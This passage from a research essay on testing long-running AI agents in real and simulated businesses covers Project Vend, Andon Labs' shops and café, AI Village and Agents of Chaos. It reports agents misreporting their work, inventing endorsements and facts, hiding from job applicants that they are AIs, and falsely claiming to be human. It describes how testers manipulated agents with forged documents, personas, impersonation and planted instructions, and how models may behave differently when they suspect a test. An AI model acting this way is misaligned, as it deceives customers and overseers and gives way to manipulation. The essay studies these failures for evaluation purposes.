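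| Wasting resources | Two agents kept a conversation going for at least nine days. Ten emails with large attachments overwhelmed a mail server. |
| False reports of completion | An agent said it had deleted a secret that was still in the mailbox. It also announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, and kept responding. |

In one case, a visitor drew larger and larger concessions from an agent by rejecting each remedy it offered for a real mistake, without having to deceive it about anything important. The agent, Ash, had published an account of its first week that named six researchers without asking them. One of the six complained, and Ash offered to remove the name. The researcher rejected this offer and each later one as inadequate. Ash erased the researchers' details from its memory files, showed what it had removed and finally agreed to leave the server. It refused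 to show the whole of its main memory file, and it offered to delete that file but then refused to do so. When its owner told it to stay, it agreed at once.

In five further cases, the attacks failed. Agents refused to forge the sender of an email, to alter stored emails directly and to spread hidden instructions to other agents. One agent also ignored more than 14 variations of a fake administrator's command. In another case, a researcher wrote to both Claude agents, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Neither agent believed the message, but they checked it by asking the account that the impostor supposedly controlled. Kozobarich points out that they reached the right conclusion by a brittle procedure. A test that scored only the outcome would have counted this as a pass.

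The failed attacks are weak evidence of safety. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one of them found a version that worked. If they had given up a little earlier, impersonation would have been listed among the failed attacks. Even after 14 independent refusals, attacks could still succeed up to 19 percent of the time, and refusals of variations on a single idea are weaker evidence because they are not independent.

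Shapira and colleagues did not document every unsuccessful attack, so nobody can work out how often attacks succeeded or compare the two models fairly. Kimi agents were involved in nine of the ten failures and Claude agents in two, but there were twice as many Kimi agents, and they may have faced many more attacks.

### Customers looking for a bargain

The journalists who tested Claudius, Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, in late 2025 mostly wanted free things. According to The Wall Street Journal, the agent followed its rules while only a handful of colleagues could message it. Then the newspaper gave nearly 70 journalists access. After an investigative reporter used more than 140 messages to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, it announced a day of free goods. When another journalist cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, it set every price to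 zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

The second version of the shop had a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, who at first refused to lower prices. The same reporter then produced forged incorporation papers and board minutes in which the board suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who accepted it after the two discussed it, and everything was free again. The reporter used her knowledge of corporate power struggles to attack the chain of command that Anthropic had just added.

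Anthropic's staff had already found a milder form of this weakness. Anthropic reports that during a vote on the supervising agent's name, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one option. Claudius eventually announced that a human colleague was the elected CEO. Other employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price or got Claudius to end every message with a particular emoji.

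After many months of this, the staff slowed down, and Anthropic brought in the newspaper partly because the novelty seemed to be wearing off. New failures can therefore become rarer because visitors are bored, even if the agent is no more secure. For the same reason, a Good–Turing estimate based on incidents that visitors caused measures the visitors' remaining ideas as well as the agent's remaining weaknesses.

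The newspaper's trial probably overstates how easily customers could do the same to the public version of Claude. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, told The Wall Street Journal that the shop's model had fewer guardrails. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that the agent's context window had filled up, which made it more likely to lose track of its goals and rules. If so, the journalists may have succeeded partly because they sent so many messages. A team could test this by filling the same agent's context with harmless chat and then asking once for free goods.

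Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with six models and more than 500 users. At each site, people usually made several attempts a day to fool the agent or get it to misbehave. In the most expensive case, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 launched a "Happy Hour" in which it sold everything for $1, including special orders, and agreed to include a Tesla Cybertruck when a customer asked.

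Another customer saw nothing worth buying and asked for credit to use later, and the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. A third customer offered $1,000 for 1,000 of these credits. The agent first recorded this as $1,000 of credit, then raised it to $50,000 after the customer corrected its arithmetic. It then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. The customer ended up with almost $49,000 of credit without paying anything.

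Andon Labs calls this a direct loss of $49,000, although the shop had only made promises and had not paid out cash. After someone questioned whether the promotion was viable, the agent asked the company for guidance and canceled the Happy Hour orders. The episode is an example of the step-by-step search, because each request built on one that the agent had just granted and no single customer needed to plan the whole sequence.

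### The price of constant attacks

Andon Labs considers these attacks an effective way to crowdsource safety testing but admits that they may "sacrifice some realism". It thinks this is the right choice for now, but may move to less hostile settings if models improve and become aware of their unusual situation.

One drawback is that an agent busy with attackers has less time to do anything else. An unprovoked behavior that occurs on average once in 200 hours of ordinary work has a 95 percent chance of appearing in 600 hours. If visitors take up four-fifths of that time, only 120 ordinary hours remain, and the chance falls to 45 percent.

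Andon Labs also found unprovoked behavior. When its staff were slow to handle some refunds, a supervising agent filled its reasoning with talk of a "nuclear" payment "apocalypse" and created many useless notes and tasks. Customers wanted their refunds, but nobody was trying to cause this reaction. In another case, a staff member asked a GPT-5 agent how it was using Amazon. The agent described a program it did not have, invented technical details when he asked for more, and never admitted the program did not exist. An attacker looking for free goods would have had little reason to explore either behavior.

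Constant attacks can also make a model suspect it is being tested. One of the Claude agents in *Agents of Chaos* told a visitor that if this was a social engineering test, it would not fall for it. An agent that suspects this may be more careful than it would be with an ordinary user.

Many of the failures that hostile visitors find are familiar to security experts. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models, and Shapira and colleagues match five of them to their own cases. According to OpenClaw's security advice, its agents are not meant for several users, and untrusted people should not have direct access to them. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their setup did not follow this advice. Their results are still useful because people will ignore the same advice in practice, but a team that had listed the OWASP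 risks as expected behaviors would count few of the results as surprises.

The clearest surprises were outcomes the visitor was not aiming for. A researcher entrusted Ash with a secret to see whether it would tell its owner. When she later asked Ash to delete the email containing the secret, it had no tool to do so. It suggested resetting its email account, asked for confirmation and went ahead. The reset left Ash unable to use email, but the secret was still on the email provider's server. A standard list of attacks would include the leak she was testing for, but probably not an agent disabling its own email without deleting the secret.

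### AI Village with and without an audience

AI Village has run both with and without visitors in its chat. In its first months, anyone watching could write to the agents. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes visitors who got the agents to program games, watch cat videos and teach mathematics in Spanish. The staff had to introduce moderation earlier than planned. In June 2025, a user promoting an obscure productivity system came close to "jailbreaking" the agents, according to AI Digest.

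Other visitors helped, which can hide failures. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* reports that Claude Opus 4 struggled for more than 75 minutes with a button that would not create its store, until a viewer noticed that the store's name was too long. One observer objected that sympathetic people were undermining the project, which the observer thought should test whether agents could win over strangers with no interest in AI. The observer's venue had declined to host the agents' event largely for this reason. A staff member mostly agreed, but added that the agents would probably never have thought of that venue without the chat.

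The staff first closed the chat partway through the merchandise contest of summer 2025. The four agents and their goal stayed the same, so this contest allows the closest comparison between open and closed chat. While the chat was open, viewers falsely reported booming demand for squirrels, Japanese bears and goldfish. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped its own design and made a bear T-shirt, as it recounts in *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*. Later in the contest, Claude Opus 4 published more than 25 promotional articles and claimed that customers were getting a mysterious 38.5 percent discount. After o3 tested the checkout and published a correction, Opus presented the dispute as part of the mystery. During the same weeks, Gemini blamed its computer for its own misclicks.

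In the days when the chat was open, the agents mainly showed gullibility, which viewers had set out to exploit. In the weeks after it closed, they produced false advertising that nobody had asked for. Part of this difference would have appeared anyway, because the agents had no stores to advertise in the first days. Gemini was also already blaming Firefox while the chat was open. The date the chat closed is uncertain too, because AI Digest's machine-written summary describes viewers advising the agents after the staff's notes suggest it had closed.

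The staff reopened the chat on July 16 for a holiday between goals. They told the agents they did not have to follow viewers' suggestions, in a message reproduced in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025). The open period ended in August. Binksmith explains that the early agents had needed help to make progress, while more capable ones could act independently. Binksmith adds that the staff wanted to be confident that the agents' strategies were their own.

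The Claude agents tried to send some 300 emails that autumn, when the chat was closed. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* traces how their false claims about one charity, Heifer International, developed. The charity had declined to use the agents' website for checking benefits, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had "validated" the site. Over dozens of emails, this grew into claims that the charity had adopted the site or was deploying it around the world. Claude Opus 4.1 had both the rejection and the supposed endorsement in its memory. The staff found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning. Only a few dozen emails reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

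Viewers could not have suggested these claims in the chat, so the claims are much easier to interpret than the bear T-shirt. An open chat might not have prevented them, since viewers had spent days telling the agents that their list of 93 contacts did not exist.

It is hard to say whether closing the chat increased the number of surprises, because by the autumn AI Village also had newer models, different goals and longer days. The open period had also produced unprovoked failures, including the contact list and a tweet in which Gemini accidentally published its own password. There is stronger evidence that closing the chat made it easier to tell where a behavior came from.

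### Labeling each finding

Researchers should label each finding as provoked if someone tried to cause it and unprovoked otherwise. They should label specific behaviors rather than whole episodes, because one episode can contain both kinds. In 2025, for example, viewers urged AI Village's agents to hold a public vote on whether o3 should remain their leader. According to AI Village, o3 announced a result in its own favor without checking, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3. Researchers would label the vote as provoked and o3's false announcement as unprovoked.

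Similarly, in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt rules from a document that the researcher could edit, and later added harmful instructions to it. Ash followed them and, without being told to, shared the document with another agent.

| Behavior | What people were trying to cause | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius sets all prices to zero | Free goods | Provoked |
| A vending agent starts a $1 sale of everything | Nothing, as far as Andon Labs reports | Unprovoked |
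| The same agent gives away almost $49,000 of credit | Cheap or free goods | Provoked |
| o3 announces a false result | An honest vote | Unprovoked |
| Ash follows the planted rules | Control of Ash | Provoked |
| Ash shares the rules with another agent | Control of Ash | Unprovoked, but depends on the attack |
| Claude agents invent endorsements | Nothing | Unprovoked |

Kapoor and colleagues recommend documenting every human intervention, because otherwise an agent can appear more independent than it was. For hostile visitors, the record should also include failed attempts and the number of messages each attempt took, since an agent that gives away its stock after 140 messages has a different weakness from one that does so after one message.

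Without such a record, working out who caused a behavior is much harder. In early 2026, agents on Moltbook attracted worldwide attention by founding a religion and declaring hostility to humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate which agents had acted alone. Moltbook's agents normally wake on a fixed schedule, every four hours or more, so an agent that people leave alone should post at fairly regular intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their mean, and treated a ratio below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a ratio above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15 percent showed signs of autonomy and 55 percent showed signs of human influence. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

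The threshold for autonomy is probably too strict. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability q each time, its long-run ratio is √(1−q), which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. An independent agent that often has nothing to post would therefore look ambiguous. But skipped posts alone cannot push the long-run ratio above 1, so the 55 percent need some other explanation, such as human prompting, technical interruptions or, for agents with few posts, chance. Researchers who run their own experiment can avoid this problem by recording who sent each message.

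### Alternating open and closed periods

AI Village opened and closed its chat as its needs changed, but a team could plan its open and closed periods in advance. It should start with a closed period, because visitors leave traces in an agent's memory, such as the rules Ash adopted. Before letting visitors in, the team can save a copy of the agent's memory and files, then restore it for the next closed period. If the experiment runs entirely on computers, the team can also run an open and a closed copy side by side. This doubles the cost but keeps a change of goal or model from distorting the comparison.

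A real shop cannot duplicate its customers, so its operators would have to alternate between closed and open periods by week or month. In closed weeks they would ask staff to shop normally, and in open weeks they would invite new attackers, since the old ones get bored. Closed periods are never completely closed, because ordinary customers also haggle. AI Village's agents similarly still read the web and receive emails from strangers, though Binksmith says the agents often ignore these emails.

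If 600 agent-hours are split equally between time with and without invited attackers, the 300 hours without them give a 78 percent chance of seeing an unprovoked behavior that occurs once in 200 hours. The chance falls to 45 percent if visitors take up four-fifths of the time. Researchers can also use what happens in the open half to decide what to look for in the closed half. After the Happy Hour, for example, Andon Labs could check whether its agents offer credit at a loss to a customer who only asks whether the shop sells gift cards.

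## Real money, real employees and live services

An agent that runs a real shop can lose real money and hire real people, who may turn up late. There are three reasons to expect more surprises from such a shop than from a simulated one. Staff, suppliers and websites respond in ways that no simulator's author wrote. Consequences persist, so stock from a bad order in April may still be on the shelf in August. The model may also be less likely to treat the situation as a test, in which case it should act more as it does in ordinary use.

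Andon Labs runs both simulated and real businesses. Its main work is testing models for AI developers before release, and Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that it puts models through its simulated vending business hundreds of times. Its shop in San Francisco and its café in Stockholm have had one run each, so their value as experiments depends on the quality of what happens in that single run.

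### Andon Market

Luna, the agent in charge of the San Francisco shop, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and chose the shop's brand and opening hours. It runs the shop using security cameras, email, a phone line and a company card (Stan, 2026, *The AI store manager fired its first human*). SFist (2026) reported that the founders did not expect the shop to make much money, and that Luna got it ready for opening day but forgot to schedule any staff.

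Luna also did not tell some job applicants that it was an AI, because it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the company's launch post. In a phone interview with NBC, Luna explained why it had chosen a particular brand of tea, although the shop sells no tea. It emailed a correction within minutes, according to Moneywise. Luna also changed the employee handbook after seeing an employee use a smartphone during a quiet spell.

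The best-known finding dates from August 2026, when one employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, leaving the shop closed for hours at a time. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that under Luna's own policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training for months but had taken no contractual step, partly because the handbook was no longer in its memory.

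According to Stan, Andon Labs then intervened, asking Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning and then dismissal, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Asking a manager whether someone is "still a good fit" already hints at an answer. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, also suspects that the people behind the project led Luna to its decision, and Andon Labs calls the firing a single event that needed a reminder. The firing is therefore closer to a provoked finding than an unprovoked one. It establishes only that a current model, given the rules and asked the question, will recommend that a person lose their job, which Andon Labs says it had not been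 sure of beforehand.

The months of leniency are better evidence about the agent, because nobody asked Luna to be lenient and the behavior kept recurring. Barmann says the employee asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew permission, but the employee bought them anyway. Later, Luna told the employee to "STOP" leaving to go to the store, because nobody else was watching the shop. One of the founders told reporters that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. But once the employee had gone, Luna hastily recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview.

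Whether the leniency was a surprise depends on how broadly the expected behaviors were worded. Andon Labs had already written in its 2025 safety report that its vending agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. A list of expected behaviors that included "the agent will give in to people who push" would have covered the snacks and the lateness, which a list that mentioned only customers would have missed.

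Andon Labs could find out what caused the recommendation by restoring Luna's memory from the day before the reminder and holding short conversations with 80 copies. It could ask 20 copies only to look up the handbook, 20 only whether the employee is a good fit, 20 both, and 20 how the staff are doing. If dismissal comes up only when copies are asked about fit, then that question was decisive and the handbook mattered little. The test wouldn't involve any employees, and Andon Labs wouldn't have to wait for another one to be late.

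Most of the shop's other findings would be just as cheap to reproduce now that somebody has seen them:

| Finding | What the real shop supplied | Would a simulation have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| No staff scheduled for opening day | A fixed date | Yes, if it included shifts |
| Some applicants not told they were dealing with an AI | Applicants who might say no | Yes, with simulated applicants |
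| Invented range of tea | A journalist's question | Yes, if somebody had thought of an interview |
| Months of leniency | An employee who kept testing the limits | Only if somebody had written such an employee |
| Handbook changed after watching the camera | A camera and a bored employee | Only with much more work |

The real setting mattered mainly because it supplied situations. The agents' behavior could often have appeared in a simulation, but the designers would have had to imagine situations such as an employee buying the snacks anyway. This supports the claim that the real world responds in ways no simulator's author wrote.

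However, an agent running a shop that is open to the public may meet few strangers, even though it still has employees and suppliers to deal with. *On Running a Real Business*, posted on the shop's own site 13 days after opening, acknowledges that some customers came out of curiosity about the AI and that this curiosity would not sustain a three-year lease. By September, the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reported no customers.

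### The Stockholm café

Mona, the café's agent, started with $21,000. It did many things well. Landymore reports that it arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, and Fortune adds that it screened job applicants and interviewed them by phone. It was much worse at ordering supplies. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a handful of staff. Some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the ordering deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also agreed to unsolicited offers.

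In the first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff said the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put Mona's odder purchases on a shelf, visible to customers, that they called the "Hall of Shame".

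A simulator that tracked stock would have caught the mistake with the gloves. It would probably not have caught the one with the oven, because its author would have had to know how the oven affects eggs. The baristas also detected mistakes rather well, at no extra cost. They noticed each absurd delivery because they had to find somewhere to put it, whereas a line reading "gloves, 3,000" is easy to miss in a long log.

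By early May, the café had made $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Some of its spending was on setup. An Andon Labs employee said Mona placed repeat orders because its limited context window no longer included what it had already bought.

These consequences lasted, but it is harder to show that their persistence caused any surprising behavior. Each strange order was already strange on the day Mona placed it. Simulated consequences can also persist. A simulated business keeps its balance from day to day, and the dead agents in Emergence World stayed dead. In a real business, however, the experimenters cannot undo the damage, so they have a reason to prevent or absorb it. Andon Labs guarantees the pay of the shop's staff, for example, and somebody has presumably covered the café's losses. An ordinary café with those losses might well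 have closed, and nobody has seen what Mona would do if the café were at serious risk of closing.

The late employee is the strongest case for persistence, because forgiving a late arrival looks kind the first time but negligent by the 17th, and a single conversation could not have revealed that. But 23 shifts is a long time to wait for one decision about one person.

The café is slow too. Tuutti reports that in November it had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that running the model often cost as much as the day's revenue or more. If Mona did something odd once in 1,000 purchases, a team would need about 3,000 purchases for a 95 percent chance of seeing it, which would take 300 days at 10 purchases a day.

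### Changing the model in a live business

Andon Labs later switched the café from Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-5.5. For most purposes, the café's record before and after such a switch is not a sound comparison of the two models.

A new model that orders no gloves may be more prudent than the old one, or it may have inherited 3,000 of them. It also inherits the old model's notes and suppliers, along with baristas who have learned which orders to question. The customers change too. The café took at least $190 a day on average in its first weeks. Ten purchases in November, even at $10 each, would come to $100. By then the novelty had worn off and the season for outdoor seating was over, and either could reduce sales under any model.

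A single model switch can still help explain some behavior. If a habit persists after the switch, the team should look for a cause in the memory system, the instructions or the staff. If the behavior changes within an hour, with the same stock and inbox, the model is a more likely cause than the season.

To compare the models, Andon Labs could run the café for eight weeks and randomly assign four weeks to each. There are 70 ways to assign the weeks, so if the models performed equally well, there would be about a 3 percent chance that all four of one model's weeks would beat all four of the other's. Notes left by one model would still influence the other. A cheaper design doesn't alternate the models by week. Both see the same stock list and messages every morning and draft their orders, but Andon Labs carries out only one set. This compares single decisions well, but it doesn't show what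 would have happened if Andon Labs had carried out the other model's orders.

In Andon Labs' later *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five small online businesses, all running at once with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) lists the conditions: $1,000 per business, a bank account and debit card, no human help, and no unsolicited messages to potential customers. All 15 businesses lost money.

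| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18–254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95–503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130–311 |

Five businesses per model are enough to support some conclusions. If we pair each GPT business with each Gemini business, the GPT one lost less in 24 of the 25 pairs, and a result that lopsided would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time. Claude lost less than Gemini in 18 of 25 pairs, which would happen by chance about 31 percent of the time. With only one business per model, the models could have ranked in almost any order. For example, if Andon Labs had run only Claude's funeral program business and Gemini's worst business, Gemini would have finished almost $200 ahead of Claude.

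The figures are also easy to misread, because the model with the smallest losses sold nothing. Faisal reports that it spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service. Whether or not the refusal helped the business, a simulator would rarely bring out such behavior, because few people building one would think to include terms of service.

The whole exercise lost $2,742 over 1,155 business-hours, not counting the cost of running the models. That is far cheaper than a lease. But there were only 12 sales, so for most of that time no customer responded to anything. Real money is easy to supply, but a team that wants real people to respond has to focus on attracting customers.

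### Does the agent think it is a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. Kapoor and colleagues note that Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI have all documented it in successive generations of models. It has become very common in some tests. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that in 96 percent of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

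A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and a model that does believe it may not act differently. But the worst case is bad enough to plan for. Suppose, as before, that a behavior occurs on average once in 200 hours, so that a team has a 95 percent chance of seeing it in 600 hours. If the behavior occurs only while the agent does not suspect a test, and the agent suspects one 96 percent of the time, that chance falls to 11 percent. The team would need 15,000 hours to bring it back to 95 percent.

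It seems plausible that running a real shop would make an agent less likely to suspect a test or simulation, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Agents have suspected one even when their accounts and correspondents were real. Agents in AI Village have called their world a simulation, although their emails can reach real people, and a Claude agent in *Agents of Chaos* suspected a social engineering test. Nobody seems to have settled the question by running the same agent in a live business and in a close copy of it, and counting how often it mentions a test in each.

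Luna would be right to suspect that Andon Market is an experiment. Andon Labs says so openly, and an agent that gives interviews to NBC about running a shop has good reason to think people are watching. A live shop can still give the test real consequences, and the agent's beliefs about those consequences may matter more than its beliefs about the test.

An agent that expects to be judged will probably be more careful than usual, so the team will see too few failures. An agent that thinks its customers are fictional may be less careful, because a false claim sent to a fictional charity harms nobody. The team will then see failures that might not happen if the agent thought the charity was real. Since both agents might write "this could be a test" in their reasoning, anyone reading the logs should record what the agent thinks is unreal or under observation, not just count the word "test".

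A replay could measure both effects. The team would take 100 decisions from a live run, with the memory and messages the agent had at the time, and give them to fresh copies with simulated tools. Half the copies would get the material unchanged, and the other half would get it with small signs that it is fake, such as a supplier whose address ends in "example.com". If the second half mentions tests more often, the team can compare how the two halves behave to estimate how much suspicion matters for that agent. If they behave the same, the suspicion is probably harmless, at least for those decisions. However, the method relies on what the agent writes, and the UK AI Security Institute's report also finds that models are getting better at controlling what their visible reasoning reveals.

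### Whether to tell the agent

Before their App Store run, Kapoor and colleagues considered whether to tell the agent that they were evaluating it, and decided to do so. Their practical reason was that concealment is becoming less effective. A capable agent may work out the truth from cues and change its behavior anyway, and future agents may come across published descriptions of the team's evaluations. Similarly, a newer model put in charge of Andon Market could well recognize the shop after months of press coverage.

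Their other reason for disclosing the test was that they wanted to measure capability, and an agent that gets an app into the App Store has shown that it can, whether or not it knew about the test. Disclosure also let them explain that the agent could freely hand over steps such as CAPTCHAs.

That argument works for successes but is weaker for failures, because an agent that knows it is being tested could hold back on purpose, and the team would then wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability. There is little reason to worry about this for an app with an on-screen breathing animation, but more reason when testing whether a model can break into a server.

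Alignment tests are different because they measure what an agent chooses to do, which can depend on who it thinks is watching. If an agent reports its mistakes honestly after its testers have announced themselves, it has shown that it can be honest when it thinks honesty counts. The test was meant to show whether it would also be honest when it didn't think it was being tested. Kapoor and colleagues make the same distinction and say that awareness of being tested mainly threatens alignment evaluations.

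Yet their own run shows how hard it is to keep the two kinds of test separate. The invented phone number is a finding about the agent's conduct, but it comes from an experiment whose disclosure suited a test of ability. The number was reserved for fictional use. The agent may have chosen it to avoid giving Apple a stranger's number, or because it thought a fictional number was good enough for a test. It may also have wanted to avoid asking for help, as Kapoor and colleagues suspect. One run's log isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because the agent learned at the same time that it was being evaluated and how it would be judged.

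A small experiment could separate the effect of telling an agent that it is being evaluated from the effect of telling it to avoid unnecessary requests for help. Researchers would give 80 copies of the agent the same form and no phone number. They would tell 20 copies only the first, 20 only the second, 20 both, and 20 neither. If 9 of 20 copies invented a phone number in one group and 2 of 20 in another, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time.

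Teams that mainly want surprises are nearly always studying conduct, since they do not know in advance which ability to test. They should usually neither announce an evaluation nor deny it. "This is not a test" would be false in every experiment described here, and Project Vend's inaccurate prompt showed how false statements make results harder to interpret. A team can truthfully tell the agent which parts are real: the customers are people, the orders will arrive, and any money it spends is gone. An agent that knows this may still suspect an experiment, but it has less excuse for treating the people in it as fictional.

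## Long runs and accumulated memory

Running an agent for longer gives every behavior more chances to occur, as in the formula 1−(1−p)^n, and builds up a history of notes, promises and debts that affects what the agent does next. A hundred new agents working for an hour each provide as many chances as one agent working for a hundred hours, but none of them builds up more than an hour of history.

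A behavior is history-dependent if its chance of occurring in the next hour depends on what has already happened in the run. For example, a new copy of Luna could not reproduce its patience with an employee who had been late 17 times. The App Store agent run by Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, invented its phone number during about 45 minutes of work, so a new copy could soon do the same thing. When an agent does something strange in week three, it is often unclear whether the behavior depended on the earlier weeks. Researchers can find out by putting new copies of the agent in the same situation, but the best-known cases lack such a comparison.

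### Errors written into memory

A false statement in an agent's notes can outlast the conversation that produced it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, measured this in 144 conversations with small language models. They replaced one of the model's answers in each conversation with either a correct answer or one containing a false statement. In some versions the false answer went only into the model's memory, and in others it influenced only the user's next question.

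The error usually faded over later rounds, but it lasted longer if it had entered through memory. Repairing the memory removed 70.2 percent of the remaining error, repairing the questions removed 27.5 percent, and doing both removed 98.3 percent. Some errors disappeared from the model's ordinary answers but came back when the researchers asked about them directly. An agent's memory can therefore contain errors that don't appear in its log, and a team could check for them by occasionally questioning a copy of the agent. The percentages may be quite different for larger models that use tools.

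If a false note is deleted from an agent's memory, the agent may write it again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop it calls error reproduction, in which an agent stores a faulty rule, acts on it, and later infers the same rule from the record of those actions. In seven of the paper's nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents that could consult both their records and their inferred rules did worse than agents with only the records. The largest drop was from 20.0 to 7.2 percent of tasks completed. The evidence for the loop itself is weaker. Later rules tended to resemble earlier ones, but a model with a fixed bias would also keep inferring the same rule from new records.

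Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief in system bugs may be an example of this loop. Its notes about past bugs led it to expect more, so it recorded each new misclick as another bug. Tekofsky reports that its complaints also made other agents doubt their own computers.

### What drops out of the context window

Agents also make mistakes when information drops out of their context window. Claudius, the shopkeeper in Project Vend, had to keep notes because the shop's full history would not have fit. Andon Labs found that its vending agents sometimes gave customers false information about their orders when the facts were no longer in context. The Stockholm café's repeat orders had a similar cause.

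Many scaffolds discard the oldest material first, so during a long run an agent can lose a rule it read once on the first day and focus instead on what people have told it recently. Luna no longer had its handbook in memory, but the employee kept arriving late and asking for favors. A team can test whether forgetting makes an agent lenient by repeating the rules every morning to one copy of it. If that copy is just as lenient as one without the reminders, forgetting is not the cause.

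Summaries lose information too. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026), which draws on months of software development with AI agents, reports that condensing an agent's context removes the links between events in a long project. It also describes "silent memory death", in which an index or server behind the memory fails while everyone keeps trusting the memory. A team that misses such a failure could mistake it for a change in the agent's character. A program could catch these failures by storing a random code in the agent's memory every day and trying to retrieve it the next.

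### The shopkeeper that claimed to be human

Claudius began claiming to be human on March 31, 2025, starting with an invented conversation about restocking with someone named "Sarah" at Andon Labs. When an Andon Labs employee pointed out that Sarah did not exist, Claudius threatened to find other restocking services. Overnight, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the Simpsons, to sign its original contract. It also promised to make deliveries in a blazer and tie. When Anthropic employees objected the next morning that a language model cannot wear clothes, Claudius became alarmed and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

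After Claudius realized that it was April Fool's Day, its notes described a meeting that never took place. In the notes, Anthropic's security team explained that, as a joke, someone had modified it to believe it was human. Claudius passed this explanation on to employees and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic presents the episode as an example of how unpredictable models can be in long-context settings. But we can't tell from one episode in about a month whether the length of the run made it more likely. If the chance was the same every day, the episode was as likely to happen on the first day as on any other.

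The case is stronger that history mattered once the episode had begun. Each claim built on an earlier one. The agent's claim that it signed contracts in person implied that it had a body, which made it consistent to claim that it could wear a tie. Unless somebody edited them, the notes also kept a false record of people tampering with the agent's beliefs, which could have influenced it weeks later.

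### Agents that raise each other's tone

Anthropic published part of an all-night conversation between Claudius and Seymour Cash, Claudius's CEO. Seymour sums up 12 hours and 47 minutes of work, which had brought in $527 and an "infinite pipeline", as "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE". Claudius calls this the absolute pinnacle of achievement and offers an "ultimate final" conclusion. Claudius also counts 27 notes about the journey, so the tone had probably entered its memory.

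Each agent answered praise with slightly stronger praise, which set the tone for the next message. Tone has no unit, but suppose each message were 3 percent more emphatic than the last. After 20 messages, the emphasis would be 1.8 times its original level, and a test that stopped there would show little more than politeness. After 100 messages, the emphasis would be 19 times its original level.

This kind of surprise depends on how many messages the agents exchange without anyone else joining in, not on how many weeks the run lasts, so looking for it takes little time. A team could leave two agents in a shared channel overnight, with no customers, and read the log in the morning.

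Andon Labs describes the same pattern in its 2025 report. Many of its models seemed to use more grandiose language over time, especially when agents talked to each other. When a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, one agent called it a breakthrough and the CEO agent replied that it would transform their "empire". In the "nuclear" payment crisis, the CEO agent had waited just over 30 minutes for staff, by its own count. In extreme cases, the sense of urgency made agents use their tools less efficiently.

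However, Andon Labs saw no agent seek power to act on its talk of empires, and over several months no operations agent overruled or bypassed the CEO. An agent's dramatic language is therefore weak evidence of what it plans to do. The two reports also should not count as independent evidence. Andon Labs was involved in both, and agents in both call their business "Vendings and Stuff", so the reports may overlap.

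### Weeks of replayed news

Experiments can study long histories without running for months. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) replays several weeks of real news, market prices and Reddit posts to an agent on a simulated clock that moves only while the agent waits. Its eight tasks range from sending a daily digest to warning of important news before market prices react. On the two tasks with reported costs, most setups averaged $4 to $16 per run.

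Jin and colleagues compared three ways of waking the agent:

| Method | How it works | A problem they observed |
|---|---|---|
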